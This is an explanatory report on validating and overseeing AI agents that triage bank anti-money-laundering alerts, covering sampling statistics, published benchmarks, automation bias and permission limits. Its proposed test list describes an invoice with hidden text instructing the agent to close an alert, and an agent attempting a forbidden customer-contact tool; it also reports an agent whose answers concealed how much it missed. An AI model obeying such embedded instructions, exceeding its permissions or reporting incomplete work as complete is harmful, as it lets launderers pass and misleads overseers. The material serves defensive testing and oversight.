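*Detection, Attribution, Narration* explains that OCBC takes some of the labels for its money-mule model from police orders to seize a customer's money, and the rest from its analysts' decisions. Using seizure orders makes the labels less dependent on the bank's own judgement of its customers. However, a seizure order records a suspicion rather than a conviction, and the orders do not cover mules the police never found.

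Testing an agent on alerts cannot measure crime that never triggered one. *TransXion* (2026) notes that even complete bank records lack reliable labels, because much illicit activity stays undiscovered. A bank could investigate a random sample of customers without alerts, but the sample would have to be very large. In the earlier illustration of a million customers, the rule misses about 500 launderers, so a sample of 1,000 customers without alerts would have only about a 40% chance of including any of them.

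### What synthetic data can and cannot replace

Synthetic data are artificial transactions that a program generates, with some laundering schemes planted among them. Because every laundering transaction is labelled, different models can be compared exactly, according to *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (2023). The program can also produce many examples of a rare crime. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) gives the example of trade-based laundering, in which criminals disguise payments as trade in goods.

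Researchers can use synthetic data to create conditions that a bank could not arrange. Östman and colleagues simulated 100,000 accounts, 1,850 of them involved in laundering, at 12 banks over 16 weeks. In one experiment, the launderers switched to new patterns halfway through. Models trained on the first half mostly did worse on later data. They recovered for a while because the new schemes began with movements that resembled the old ones.

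A generator contains only the schemes its designers thought of. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) warns of "detection bias", which arises when synthetic data include the same patterns a model learned to detect. Östman and colleagues acknowledge that real schemes are more varied and that their simulated criminals do not learn from being caught. They also had no real records to set the generator's parameters, so they tuned it until a simple model came close to a 98% false-positive rate, the top of a range others had published, and the artificial bank's realism is limited by the accuracy of that figure.

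The public data sets are also hard to use for testing agents, because they consist mainly of transactions and links between accounts, while the importer's alert depends on an insurance policy, sales records and invoices. A bank can write such documents itself and add them to a disguised copy of an old case. It can use these invented files to test whether an agent can recognise a scheme, but not to estimate how often the agent will be wrong on the bank's real alerts, because that depends on the mix of customers and crimes.

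### Closure error rate and missed share

Suppose a bank tests an agent on 100,000 alerts, of which 4,000 are reportable.

| | Reportable | Not reportable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent closes | 400 | 79,600 | 80,000 |
| Agent escalates | 3,600 | 16,400 | 20,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |

The closure error rate is the share of the agent's closed alerts that should have been reported, here 400 of 80,000, or 0.5%. The missed share is the share of all reportable alerts that the agent wrongly closed, here 400 of 4,000, or 10%. A supplier could truthfully advertise that 99.5% of the agent's closures are correct, even though the agent wrongly closes one in ten reportable alerts.

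The two figures differ so much because nearly all the closed alerts are harmless. If the bank lowered its thresholds and the agent correctly closed another 80,000 harmless alerts, the closure error rate would fall to 0.25%, but the agent would still miss the same 400 cases. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because an agent that closed every alert would be right 96% of the time.

A bank therefore needs both the closure error rate and the missed share. It can estimate the closure error rate from a sample of closed alerts. To estimate the missed share, it also has to investigate the alerts the agent escalated and count how many were reportable.

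### How many closures to check

Let p be the agent's true closure error rate. A randomly chosen closure is correct with probability 1 − p, so n of them are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The bank wants a sample so large that an agent with error rate p would have only a 5% chance of getting through without an error:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.5%, this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.0050125 = 597.6, which rounds up to 598 closures. If experts check 598 random closures and find none that should have been reported, the bank can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.5%. In the example, an error rate just under 0.5% would still mean a missed share of almost 10%. For the missed share to be below 1%, the agent must wrongly close fewer than 40 of the 4,000 reportable alerts, which is an error rate below 0.05%. To show that with the same confidence,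 experts would have to check 5,990 random closures and find no errors.

One error changes the conclusion considerably. The table shows the highest rates that are still plausible at 95% confidence, using the same totals as the example.

| Errors found | 598 closures: error rate | 598 closures: missed share | 5,990 closures: error rate | 5,990 closures: missed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 10% | 0.05% | 1% |
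| 1 | 0.79% | 16% | 0.08% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 1.05% | 21% | 0.11% | 2.1% |

With one error in 598, the bank no longer has evidence that the agent's error rate is below 0.5%. This does not prove that the rate is above 0.5%, since the observed rate is only 0.17%.

Checking more closures after finding an error, until the figures look acceptable, makes it easier for a bad agent to pass. A sample of 947 with at most one error also supports a rate below 0.5%, but only if the bank chose that size in advance. If it plans to check 598, finds an error and then extends the sample to 947, an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Planning for 947 from the start also makes a good agent more likely to pass. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05% would pass the test of 598 closures 74% of the time and the test of 947 closures 92% of the time.

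The calculation assumes that the experts recognise every reportable alert. If they recognise only four out of five, 598 clean closures support a rate below 0.625%, not 0.5%. Checking 5,990 files at an hour each would take one person more than three years, though this is less than a tenth of the work of reviewing all 80,000 closures by hand.

### The test, step by step

Before seeing any results, the bank should write down what missed share it will accept and how many errors will stop the test. It can reasonably compare the agent's missed share with that of its own staff, which it can estimate by re-checking alerts that analysts closed. A missed share of 5% might be lower than the staff's at one bank and higher at another.

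1. Replay old alerts. The agent works through past alerts using only the records that existed on the day. The bank has to remove the analyst's notes, any later SAR and any sign that it closed the account, since each gives away the answer. It should also favour recent cases, because a language model may have read about an older prosecution in its training data.

2. Have experts re-decide a sample blind. Two experienced investigators read each file without seeing the agent's recommendation, the original decision or each other's answer, and a third settles disagreements. How often the first two disagree indicates how firm the answer key is. The sample must include closures on which the agent and the original analyst agreed, because both may have been wrong.

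3. Run the agent in parallel with staff. Staff decide every new alert as usual while the system records the agent's recommendation and hides it from them. This exposes problems that old files conceal, such as missing records and slow databases. The bank should then follow the alerts that the agent would have closed for at least several months. A police request or a seizure order may reveal a mistake that the staff also made.

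4. Release the agent in stages. It might begin with sanctions alerts where the birth dates are decades apart, and close only a small random part of them, with staff checking every closure. The bank enlarges that part, or adds another type of alert, only after a planned sample has passed.

The stopping threshold should match the sample size. For a planned sample of 947 closures, for instance, a second error would suspend automatic closure for that type of alert until the bank has found the cause and repeated the test on fresh cases. Reusing the same cases would mostly show that the bank had fixed those errors. Some mistakes, such as a closure based on an invented document, should stop the test immediately.

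### Repeat runs, rare crimes and customer groups

If an agent wrongly closes the importer's alert in one run out of ten, a single test run will usually miss the problem. By the same sample-size formula, the bank would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong closure. That is impractical for every alert, so the bank could run most alerts a few times and reserve long series for difficult ones. Repeat runs do not enlarge the main sample, so ten runs on each of 60 alerts still count as a sample of 60.

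A random sample contains few cases of rare crimes. If one type of crime accounts for 1% of closures, a sample of 598 will include about six of them. Even if the agent closed all six correctly, the bank could conclude only that its error rate for that crime is below 39%. The bank should therefore also test the agent on every confirmed case it has of a rare crime, and on invented ones. It should report these results separately, because a sample with extra rare cases doesn't represent the ordinary flow of alerts.

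Until an agent has passed such a test, the bank can exclude that crime from the agent's work, but it can't rely on the monitoring rule's label alone to do so. The importer's alert is labelled as structuring, but the wires to a young trading company could point to trade-based laundering. The agent has to notice that the case may involve a crime it hasn't been tested on, and hand it over.

The bank needs separate results for each customer group for the same reason. An agent might perform well on average but wrongly escalate honest customers whose names have several spellings in the Roman alphabet, or wrongly close alerts on companies whose documents are in a language it reads poorly. The bank can compare error rates between groups, using a large enough sample of each. It can also change only the owner's name in the importer's file and run the agent again to check that the recommendation stays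 the same, as it should.

### Why ordinary model validation fits poorly

Banks have long validated numerical models. According to *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance*, this work assumes that the same inputs produce a stable, repeatable output, which validators can compare with a mathematical ground truth. A loan-default model fits this assumption well because it takes the same types of figures for every borrower and returns a probability, and the bank later sees who defaulted.

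An agent chooses its own inputs, so it may search the company register in one run on the importer's alert and skip it in the next. It can also reach the right recommendation for a bad reason, for example by escalating the alert because it mistook the owner for someone with the same name. Validators may never learn the true outcome, which they would need for comparison.

Banks disagree about whether to validate language models. *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) reports that, of 13 banks Risk.net asked, only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs did so by default, while the others decided according to risk. In *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, the head of AI at a large global bank argues that "you cannot validate a foundation model", the general-purpose model on which applications are built. Krishan Kumar Sharma, who works on model risk at Citi, accepts that this is difficult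 but wants banks to validate each application before using it. He says tests support his proposal, though their results are confidential. US regulators left generative AI out of their new model guidance in April 2026, so banks have some freedom to choose.

Sharma's approach is the more useful one here, because a bank does not need to know everything a language model can do. It needs to know what one agent does with its own alerts, databases and permissions. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a test plan of this kind. Hsu is a former head of the OCC, and the draft comes from MLCommons, a non-profit organisation that develops AI benchmarks. The plan covers routine work, difficult cases and deliberate attempts to make the agent fail, and it examines the agent's actions as well as its answers. For the importer's alert, such tests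 might include these:

- The company register is offline. The agent should record a failed search, not an absence of findings.
- An invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to close the alert. The agent should ignore the instruction and flag the document.
- The KYC file and the company register name different owners. The agent should report the conflict.
- The agent has access to a tool for contacting customers, which its instructions forbid it to use. Even a blocked attempt to use it should count against the agent.

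Hsu and colleagues propose setting minimum standards before testing and keeping the results separate instead of merging them into one score. An agent that fails a safety standard cannot be approved, however good its average is. In their example, an agent that triages alerts must never invent a fact in a draft narrative or attempt a forbidden action. It may only make recommendations and has no authority to close cases. Its approval lasts a month, or less if the model, its tools or the types of crime it handles change materially. The draft paper reports no results from real banks, so it is not yet known whether these tests predict failures in use.

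### The Federal Reserve study of sanctions screening

Sanctions screening is easier to test, because a name either refers to a listed organisation or does not. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) of the Federal Reserve Board compared language models with fuzzy matching, the conventional software that scores how similar two pieces of text are.

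Researchers tested eight language models, four large and four small, on 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the US sanctions lists, covering ten countries. They paired each name or address with an exact match, an unrelated entry, a near match that referred to the same organisation or place, and a near match that did not. For example, "Mellat Ins. Co." should match "Mellat Insurance Company", but "Mellot Insurance Corp." should not. GPT-4o, which was not one of the models tested, helped write the near matches, and people reviewed them. Each model scored all 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100.

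The strongest fuzzy method standardised abbreviations and then combined several measures of similarity. The large language models produced 92% fewer false positives than this method and detected 11% more true matches, averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95. The small models produced 80% fewer false positives and detected the same 11% more true matches. The 11% is a relative gain, so if fuzzy matching had found 80 of 100 true matches, the language models would have found about 89. Standardising the text alone reduced the language models' advantage in detection over ordinary fuzzy methods from 40% to about 17%.

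The large language models were far slower than fuzzy matching, averaging 180 seconds for 400 comparisons, while fuzzy matching took about seven milliseconds. At those speeds, a million comparisons made one after another would take 125 hours with a large language model and less than 20 seconds with fuzzy matching. Allen and Hatfield also tried a cascade, in which simple software settles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. This cut the running time by 45% with almost no change in accuracy, and using the fastest model halved it again. They give no dollar figures for the cost of running the models or for the staff time that fewer false positives would save.

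These results support using a language model to sort possible matches, but they do not show that it can safely dismiss them unsupervised. Half of the test pairs were true matches, compared with a median of 0.00004% in the Bank Policy Institute's study, so a bank's share of false alarms will be very different. The test left out names of individuals and the transliterated Arabic, Russian, Chinese and Farsi names that cause many of the hardest cases. It also compared names or addresses in pairs, while a bank screens each payment against a whole list. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may well be faster and more accurate.

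### Tests of agents on laundering cases

Researchers have published few tests of agents that investigate on their own. The newest, *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), covers 24 real cryptocurrency incidents and 5.05 million transfers on the Ethereum blockchain. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, started each case with a few known transfers, chose its own searches for up to 50 rounds, and then listed the transfers it classified as part of the laundering.

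On average across the cases, 81% of the transfers the agent listed were correct, and it found 60% of those it should have listed. But in the three largest cases, it found less than 2% of the laundering transfers, because it stopped after retrieving a small fraction of them. Across all 24 cases combined, it found under 2% of the roughly 690,000 laundering transfers. Most of what it listed in the large cases was correct, so a reader could not tell from its answers how much was missing. In a much smaller case, it retrieved all 189 relevant transfers but listed only the one it had received as a clue.

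Stopping too early would be particularly dangerous in an agent that closes alerts, because an incomplete search can make a launderer's file look clean. In other respects, the test is more like tracing stolen money than triaging a bank's alerts. Every case involved a known crime, so the agent never had to recognise an innocent customer. It could follow money from account to account on a public ledger, while a bank usually can't follow a payment once it reaches another bank. It had no KYC file or customer documents. The answer key is also debatable. In one case, the agent saw but left out 193 transfers that the key counted as relevant, and 192 of them had a value of zero. Fu and colleagues ran each case only once in the main test, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

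*An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (2026) has a subject closer to banking but uses synthetic data. Its system covers 13 kinds of threat. On transactions, it scored 0.303, against 0.227 for fixed rules, on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. This improves on a weak baseline, and the paper calls retraining on real labelled data essential before live use. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025) used structured walkthroughs of onboarding, monitoring and escalation, with data from OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles. Walkthroughs can reveal a missing step or an unclear explanation, but they do not produce an error rate.

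OCBC's live system comes closest to ordinary alert work, although its language model only explains the results. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* reports that after OCBC replaced its rules, monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, and the share that analysts confirmed as money mules rose from 61% to 89%. Confirmed cases therefore roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month. The scoring model covers between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, but analysts can investigate only about 100, so these figures do not show how many mules are among the rest. Analysts also saw the language model's explanation with each alert, and their decisions feed back into the system's training data. If they accept one of the system's mistakes, later training could reinforce it. OCBC could check for this by giving analysts a random sample of high-scoring and low-scoring cases to decide without seeing the scores or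 explanations.

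## Keeping human review effective

Until testing justifies automatic closure, a bank will usually want a person to approve each closure an agent proposes. That approval protects crime victims only if the reviewer notices when the agent is wrong, and automation bias makes this less likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the bias persists with new AI tools, though its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

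### How approval turns into a formality

In the earlier test example, the agent proposed closing 80,000 alerts and was wrong about 400 of them. Reviewing every closure at 4 minutes each takes about 5,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for three people. At 20 minutes each, it takes about 26,700 hours, or a year's work for 15. A manager who has promised savings will prefer the shorter review and may set a target of 120 files a day to match. A reviewer who spends longer on a doubtful file then falls behind. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when their mental workload is heavy.

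Quick human reviews can miss serious defects even without AI. Attorneys at a court in Los Angeles check requests for default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not answered a claim, here usually over a debt. They spend an average of four minutes on each case, although the files run to about 55 pages and the law sets more than a dozen requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 92 requests. The court had granted all of them, including six with defects serious enough to require rejection. Law students whom the researchers had trained to look for defects needed about 14 minutes per case.

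Longer reviews bring a different problem, which is that reviewers rarely see an error. The agent is wrong once in 200 closures, so someone who reads 24 files a day will find a wrong closure about every eight working days. If the agent improves to one error in 2,000, they will find one about every four months. Crosman (2026) reported in *Another potential AI problem* that banks have started to worry about "glazed-eyed workers" who miss the mistakes of a model that is usually right.

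Paying people for accurate results does little to solve this. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a reviewer who works with an AI assistant. The assistant errs with probability p, and a reviewer who makes effort e catches an error with probability q(e), so the final answer is wrong with probability p(1 − q(e)). As p shrinks, effort makes less difference to the result. Suppose a bank pays a bonus for each correct file. If the agent errs in 0.5% of files and careful reading catches 70% of those errors, careful reading changes the outcome in 0.35% of files. The bonus would have to be about $2,900 per file to make careful reading worth $10 more to the reviewer than approving the file unread. If the agent made a tenth as many errors, the bonus would have to be ten times as large.

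The agent's writing can also make a reviewer less careful. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) evaluated an agent that investigated fraud cases and could depart from a statistical model's verdict if it gave reasons. The agent's coherent rationales did not indicate better judgement and were a source of "misplaced confidence". The setup resembles AML work, where an agent might fluently explain away a high monitoring score.

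Disagreeing with the agent is often riskier than agreeing. Investigators who reject a closure have to write down reasons, fall behind their target and take the blame alone if the alert turns out to be harmless. If they approve a bad closure, they share responsibility with everyone who bought, tested and approved the agent, and probably nobody finds out. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) traces much over-reliance to incentives like these and tested bonuses aimed at the cases where human effort mattered most. The bonuses improved the combined performance of people and AI, but they increased mental workload, and participants completed fewer tasks. A cheaper first step is to require a one-line reason for approvals as well as rejections, so that agreeing doesn't take less paperwork than disagreeing.

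### What experiments have found

No published trials have tested AML investigators reviewing an agent's closures, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of work. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority ran the largest relevant experiment, on credit decisions (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025, *Credit where credit is due*). It recruited 8,860 British adults online and showed each of them five invented credit applications that an algorithm had accepted or refused. Participants imagined they were the applicant, knew the algorithm could make mistakes, and earned money for correctly judging whether to accept or challenge its decision.

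Three of the five decisions were wrong. In the first, the algorithm used a debt record that did not match the applicant's profile. In the second, it refused someone with an income of £180,000 solely because of past debt collections. In the third, it ignored relevant facts, including an income of £280,000. The researchers randomly varied the explanation that came with the decisions. The table shows the share of participants who challenged each error and the share who felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision.

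| | Overview of the available data | Factors the algorithm used | Both | Both, plus the exact decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant facts ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Fuller explanations made people more confident and worse at finding flaws in the algorithm's logic. Belton and colleagues suggest that a stated rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed the rule rather than whether the rule made sense. An investigator could make the same mistake with the importer. If the agent's file cites a policy that allows closure when sales records match the deposits, the investigator may confirm the match without asking whether the market stall exists.

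The participants were members of the public, the algorithm was a simple decision tree, and most of the decisions they saw were wrong or easy to judge. Trained investigators might do better, but they would also encounter errors far less often, which would probably hurt their performance.

Worledge and colleagues found more encouraging results in a trial with a language model. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and then 12 debt cases each, with a limit of ten minutes per case. Some students worked alone, while others saw the model's recommendation on each legal requirement, with quotations and tables they could open in the original documents. Those who saw the recommendations were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time per requirement.

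The gains were largest where students had to find a particular fact in a long file. For example, errors in checking the balance owed fell by 62%. Judging whether the company suing had proved that it owned the debt takes more reasoning, and both groups found only half of the six defects in that proof. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some on points that people working alone got right. The results suggest that cited evidence helps a reviewer confirm the importer's 11 deposits, but helps much less in deciding why she made them.

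Reviewers also need to recognise when a file does not support any conclusion. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could always decline to answer. The questions were hard and chosen because the AI's advice on them was wrong. Access to that advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. Participants with the advice were correct about a third as often as those without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors helped only partly. An approval screen that offers only "approve" and "reject" would make this problem worse, so approval screens should include a third option for insufficient evidence.

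*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a medical trial that tested whether people notice when a system deteriorates. In the trial, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Only six of them mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. Few noticed even though the drop was much more abrupt than most failures in practice.

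Other results are mixed. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding analysis written by a language model to an AI's recommendation did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on the AI. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people looked for harmful behaviour in AI systems. Those with an AI assistant often kept its assessments and draft reports with little change. Participants rated 43% of the exchanges as serious with the assistant's help, compared with 14% without it. The assistant may have helped them provoke worse behaviour, or they may have adopted its view of what counted as serious.

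Automation bias long predates language models. Less Clicks, a business newsletter, describes a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people with an automated aid missed 41% of the critical events that the aid failed to flag, while people without the aid missed 3%. The same researchers found a year later that the bias weakened when people were accountable for their decisions. This is consistent with the case for asking reviewers to justify approvals, provided the bank holds them accountable when they agree with the agent as well as when they disagree.

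### The argument that oversight rules can protect bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. Requiring human oversight then does harm, because it lets an agency adopt a flawed system and point to the reviewer as the safeguard. When the system fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer.

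Green wrote about governments, but the argument also applies to a bank whose agent wrongly closes 400 reportable alerts a year. If an employee clicks "approve" on each one, the bank can tell its board that a human made every decision, but the alerts are still wrongly closed, and the record now names the employee as the approver.

Two experiments suggest that people trust automated decisions more when a human is involved, whether or not the human improves them. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) tested investment advice at a large European savings bank. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker had the final say than when it came from the AI alone, and the banker's involvement did not lower its quality. The extra trust did no harm because the advice was sound. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), adding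 a person made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate.

The usual reply is that oversight fails when organisations add it as an afterthought. The consultancy BCG argues that it works if designers plan for it from the start and make problems easy to spot and escalate. BCG sells such advice, but the law students' results partly support this claim. The assistant provided citations to make checking easy, and the students caught most of its mistakes.

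Green's remedy is compatible with this reply. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that any human oversight they propose works, and submit both to public review. The practical disagreement is therefore about who has to prove what. Green's position is safer for a bank, which should not count human approval as a safeguard until it has measured how many errors its reviewers catch. The bank also should not assume that people are more careful than AI. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), human advisers endorsed 13 to 14% of high-risk fraudulent investments, while the AI models endorsed almost none.

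### Comparing the designs

The table compares ways of reviewing the 80,000 closures, assuming that a careful review takes 20 minutes and catches 70% of wrong closures. The last row also assumes that the 10% of closures the agent is least certain about contain half of its errors. A bank would need to replace these assumptions with its own measurements.

| Design | Staff hours | Wrong closures left, of 400 | What it tends to miss |
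|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every file in 4 minutes | 5,300 | Unknown | Anything that a plausible summary hides |
| Approve every file in 20 minutes | 26,700 | 120 | Missing evidence, and rare errors once attention fades |
| Decide on every file before seeing the recommendation | 26,700 | 120 | Records absent from the file, and errors that the reviewer shares with the agent |
| Add a second, blind review of every file | 53,300 | 36 at best | Hard cases that fool both reviewers |
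| Review a random 5% | 1,300 | 386 | Nearly every error outside the sample |
| Review uncertain cases only | 2,700 | 260 | Confident mistakes |

Having reviewers decide before they see the agent's recommendation is a popular remedy for automation bias, because the agent cannot influence their initial view. But in the heart-sound trial, according to Neely, physicians who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's did no better overall than those who saw it first. In the final stage, when the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, against 65% for the other group. The trial was small and tested a single diagnostic skill, so it does not rule out the method for bank files. *ContextBuddy* (2025), a study of computer-security alert investigation, warns that delaying a recommendation can lead experienced analysts to reject good advice. The tool it describes presents evidence for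 and against each explanation without recommending one.

A blind second review will probably leave more than 36 errors. That figure assumes that each reviewer misses 30% and that their mistakes are unrelated, so that together they miss 9%, but both are likely to miss the same cases. If the agent never retrieved the importer's wires, two people reading its file will both see a shopkeeper with good takings. The second reviewer should therefore search the bank's systems directly. The bank should also hide whether a person or an agent proposed the closure, because knowing this can change the reviewer's verdict. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) describes an experiment in which education experts were given identical recommendations for grading student work. Those who believed the recommendations came from an AI intervened more when they found them too harsh.

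Reviewing a random sample corrects few errors, but it is the only design that takes little reviewer time and still gives a fair estimate of how many there are. Reviewing uncertain cases makes the best use of reviewers' hours, if the agent's uncertainty is a good guide to its mistakes. Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* reports that Bastani and Cachon's research supports using systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know which work to check. An agent may not be that predictable. In the AMLBench test on cryptocurrency, nothing in the agent's answers showed how much it had missed.

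Combining the last two designs works better than using either alone. Reviewing the 8,000 least certain closures and a random 4,000 of the rest would take about 4,000 hours, less than spending four minutes approving each closure. Under the table's assumptions, it would catch about 148 of the 400 errors, or 37%. The four-minute approvals would do better only if reviewers working at that speed caught more than 37% of wrong closures, and the bank can test whether they do.

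### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

The bank prepares test files in which the agent's proposed closure is wrong, mixes them into the ordinary queue and counts how many the reviewers reject. Confirmed past cases are a good source for these files, if the bank changes the identifying details and has the agent write a plausible closure for each. Staff should know about the test but not which files are part of it. The system must remove the files after review so that they don't lead to police reports about invented customers.

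Suppose a reviewer finds 35 of 50 planted errors. The catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56 to 81%. If the whole team catches errors at this rate, about 120 of the 400 wrong closures would get through, with a range of about 76 to 175 based on the interval. The share of reportable alerts the bank misses would fall from 10% to about 3%. Having a human approve every closure would therefore be a real improvement, but far from complete protection.

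The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones. A wrong account balance is easy to catch, so relying on errors like that would overstate the reviewer's catch rate. A useful set also includes files that leave out an important record, cite a policy that does not apply, or report every fact correctly but draw the wrong conclusion. The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment suggests that catch rates will differ greatly between these types, but fifty files are too few to measure the differences. If the reviewer finds seven of ten errors of one type, the confidence interval for that catch rate runs from about 40% to 89%. Estimating the overall catch rate to within five percentage points either way would take about 320 planted errors, which a bank could collect over a year or across a team.

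Planting many errors at once also distorts the measured catch rate. If one file in 20 is a test, reviewers see errors ten times as often as they normally would and may stay more alert. Planting a few test files at a time gives a more realistic rate. A bank could still plant more errors to keep reviewers attentive, as long as it does not treat the higher catch rate as normal.

The bank also needs to count wrong rejections, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 50 planted errors. If reviewers reject 2% of the 79,600 correct closures, they create nearly 1,600 needless investigations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice from an AI, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice.

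### Signs that review is failing

Planted errors take time to prepare, so a bank will also want to monitor its routine records for signs of weak review. Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What may be wrong | Innocent reading | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no rejections | Reviewers approve by habit | The agent is nearly always right | Planted errors |
| Very short reviews | Nobody reads the files | The alerts are simple, such as a sanctions match with a different birth date | Compare times for the same type of alert |
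| Reviewers rarely open source records | They trust the agent's summary | The screen already displays the records | Watch a few reviews |
| Reviews speed up late in the day | Fatigue, or a target to meet | Staff save easy files for last | Assign files in random order |
| One person rejects far less than colleagues | That person defers to the agent | That person gets easier files | Give several people the same files |
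| Managers often reverse rejections | Staff learn not to disagree | New staff are still making mistakes | Have someone outside the team decide blind |

A low rejection rate is consistent with careful review more often than one might expect. If 0.5% of closures are wrong, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors and never rejects a correct closure will reject only about one file in 285. That reviewer would still have about a 17% chance of rejecting none of the 500 files read in a month. A bank that set a minimum rejection rate would teach its staff to reject a few correct closures to meet it.

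Records of rejections can still reveal that reviewers lack the authority to overrule the AI. *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, an article in the trade publication People Managing People, recommends checking whether the person named as accountable for AI decisions has ever overruled one. If nobody has done so in a year, but staff catch planted errors, the approval process or a manager is probably preventing rejections.

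### Practice, and how new investigators learn

Most reviewers learned to recognize suspicious activity by doing the initial reviews that agents are now taking over. A junior reviewer who works through hundreds of ordinary shopkeepers' accounts learns what normal takings look like, and can then notice when an importer makes three weeks of unusual deposits.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) models how this skill fades. Let h be the share of cases in which a person engages fully with the evidence, π the share in which the AI is wrong, φ the rate at which people learn from those failures, and γ the rate at which unused skill decays. Skill holds steady only if φπh is at least γ(1 − h), so the smallest workable share is

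h = γ / (φπ + γ)

As the AI improves, there are fewer failures to learn from and this share grows. Suppose, for example, that φ is 20 times γ. If the agent is wrong in 5% of cases, staff must work through half of all cases properly. If it is wrong in 0.5%, they must work through 91%, which would cancel most of the savings.

The formula assumes that people learn nothing from checking a correct answer. The paper shows that the pattern holds if they learn something, as long as it is less than they learn from a failure. But if people learn a twentieth as much from a correct file as from a failure, the required share in the same example drops from 91% to about 48%. Nobody has measured these rates for AML investigators, so the model is better evidence that skill needs deliberate upkeep than of how much it needs.

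Inexperienced reviewers are the most at risk of being misled by AI errors. *The Institutional Window* cites a 2023 study of X-ray readers in which the least experienced gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. A new investigator who has only seen alerts with a recommendation attached may have no independent judgment to rely on.

A bank can reserve a random share of alerts for people to investigate without seeing the agent's file or recommendation. Junior staff would take many of these, with a senior colleague checking their work, and experienced staff would take some to keep in practice. If the agent also processes these alerts without showing investigators its results, as in the parallel run before release, the bank can use the same training work to help measure the agent's performance. At an hour each, 2,000 alerts a year would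 occupy a little more than one full-time employee, plus the time senior staff spend checking.

Training should also show reviewers real cases that the agent wrongly closed, grouped by cause. This gives them a more accurate idea of where the agent fails than a general warning that AI makes errors. Planted errors can serve the same purpose if the bank promptly tells reviewers which ones they missed and what in the file should have alerted them. The bank should keep individual scores on these tests out of pay decisions at first, because reviewers who fear the test will put their effort into spotting test files.

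## Limiting, monitoring and stopping the agent

Reviewers miss some of an agent's mistakes, and nobody reads most of the alerts it closes on its own. A bank therefore has to restrict what the agent can do, notice when its behaviour changes, and be able to stop it while staff keep handling alerts.

### What the agent may reach

A bank can instruct an agent never to freeze an account, but it is safer not to give the agent a login that can freeze one. In the table below, "read" means seeing a record, "write" means adding a note, draft or request, and "act" means making a change that takes effect at once.

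| System | Permission | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Customer files and transactions | Read | Only the customer under review and directly connected accounts |
| Earlier SARs | Read | Only through an agent that cannot reach outside websites |
| Company registers and news sites | Read | Approved sites, with as few details as possible in each search |
| Case system | Write | New notes and drafts, with no power to alter old entries |
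| Alert status | Act | Only types of alert on which the agent has passed its tests |
| SAR form | Write | A draft, which an authorised person files |
| Account controls | Write | A request for a hold, which a person must approve |
| Messages to customers | None | An investigator asks for any documents |
| Monitoring rules, activity logs and the agent's own instructions | None | Staff change these through a separate process |

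An agent that searches outside websites can give away information as well as collect it. If it searches for the importer's name together with the word "structuring", whoever runs the site can tell that somebody suspects her. A search for the trading company's registered name reveals much less.

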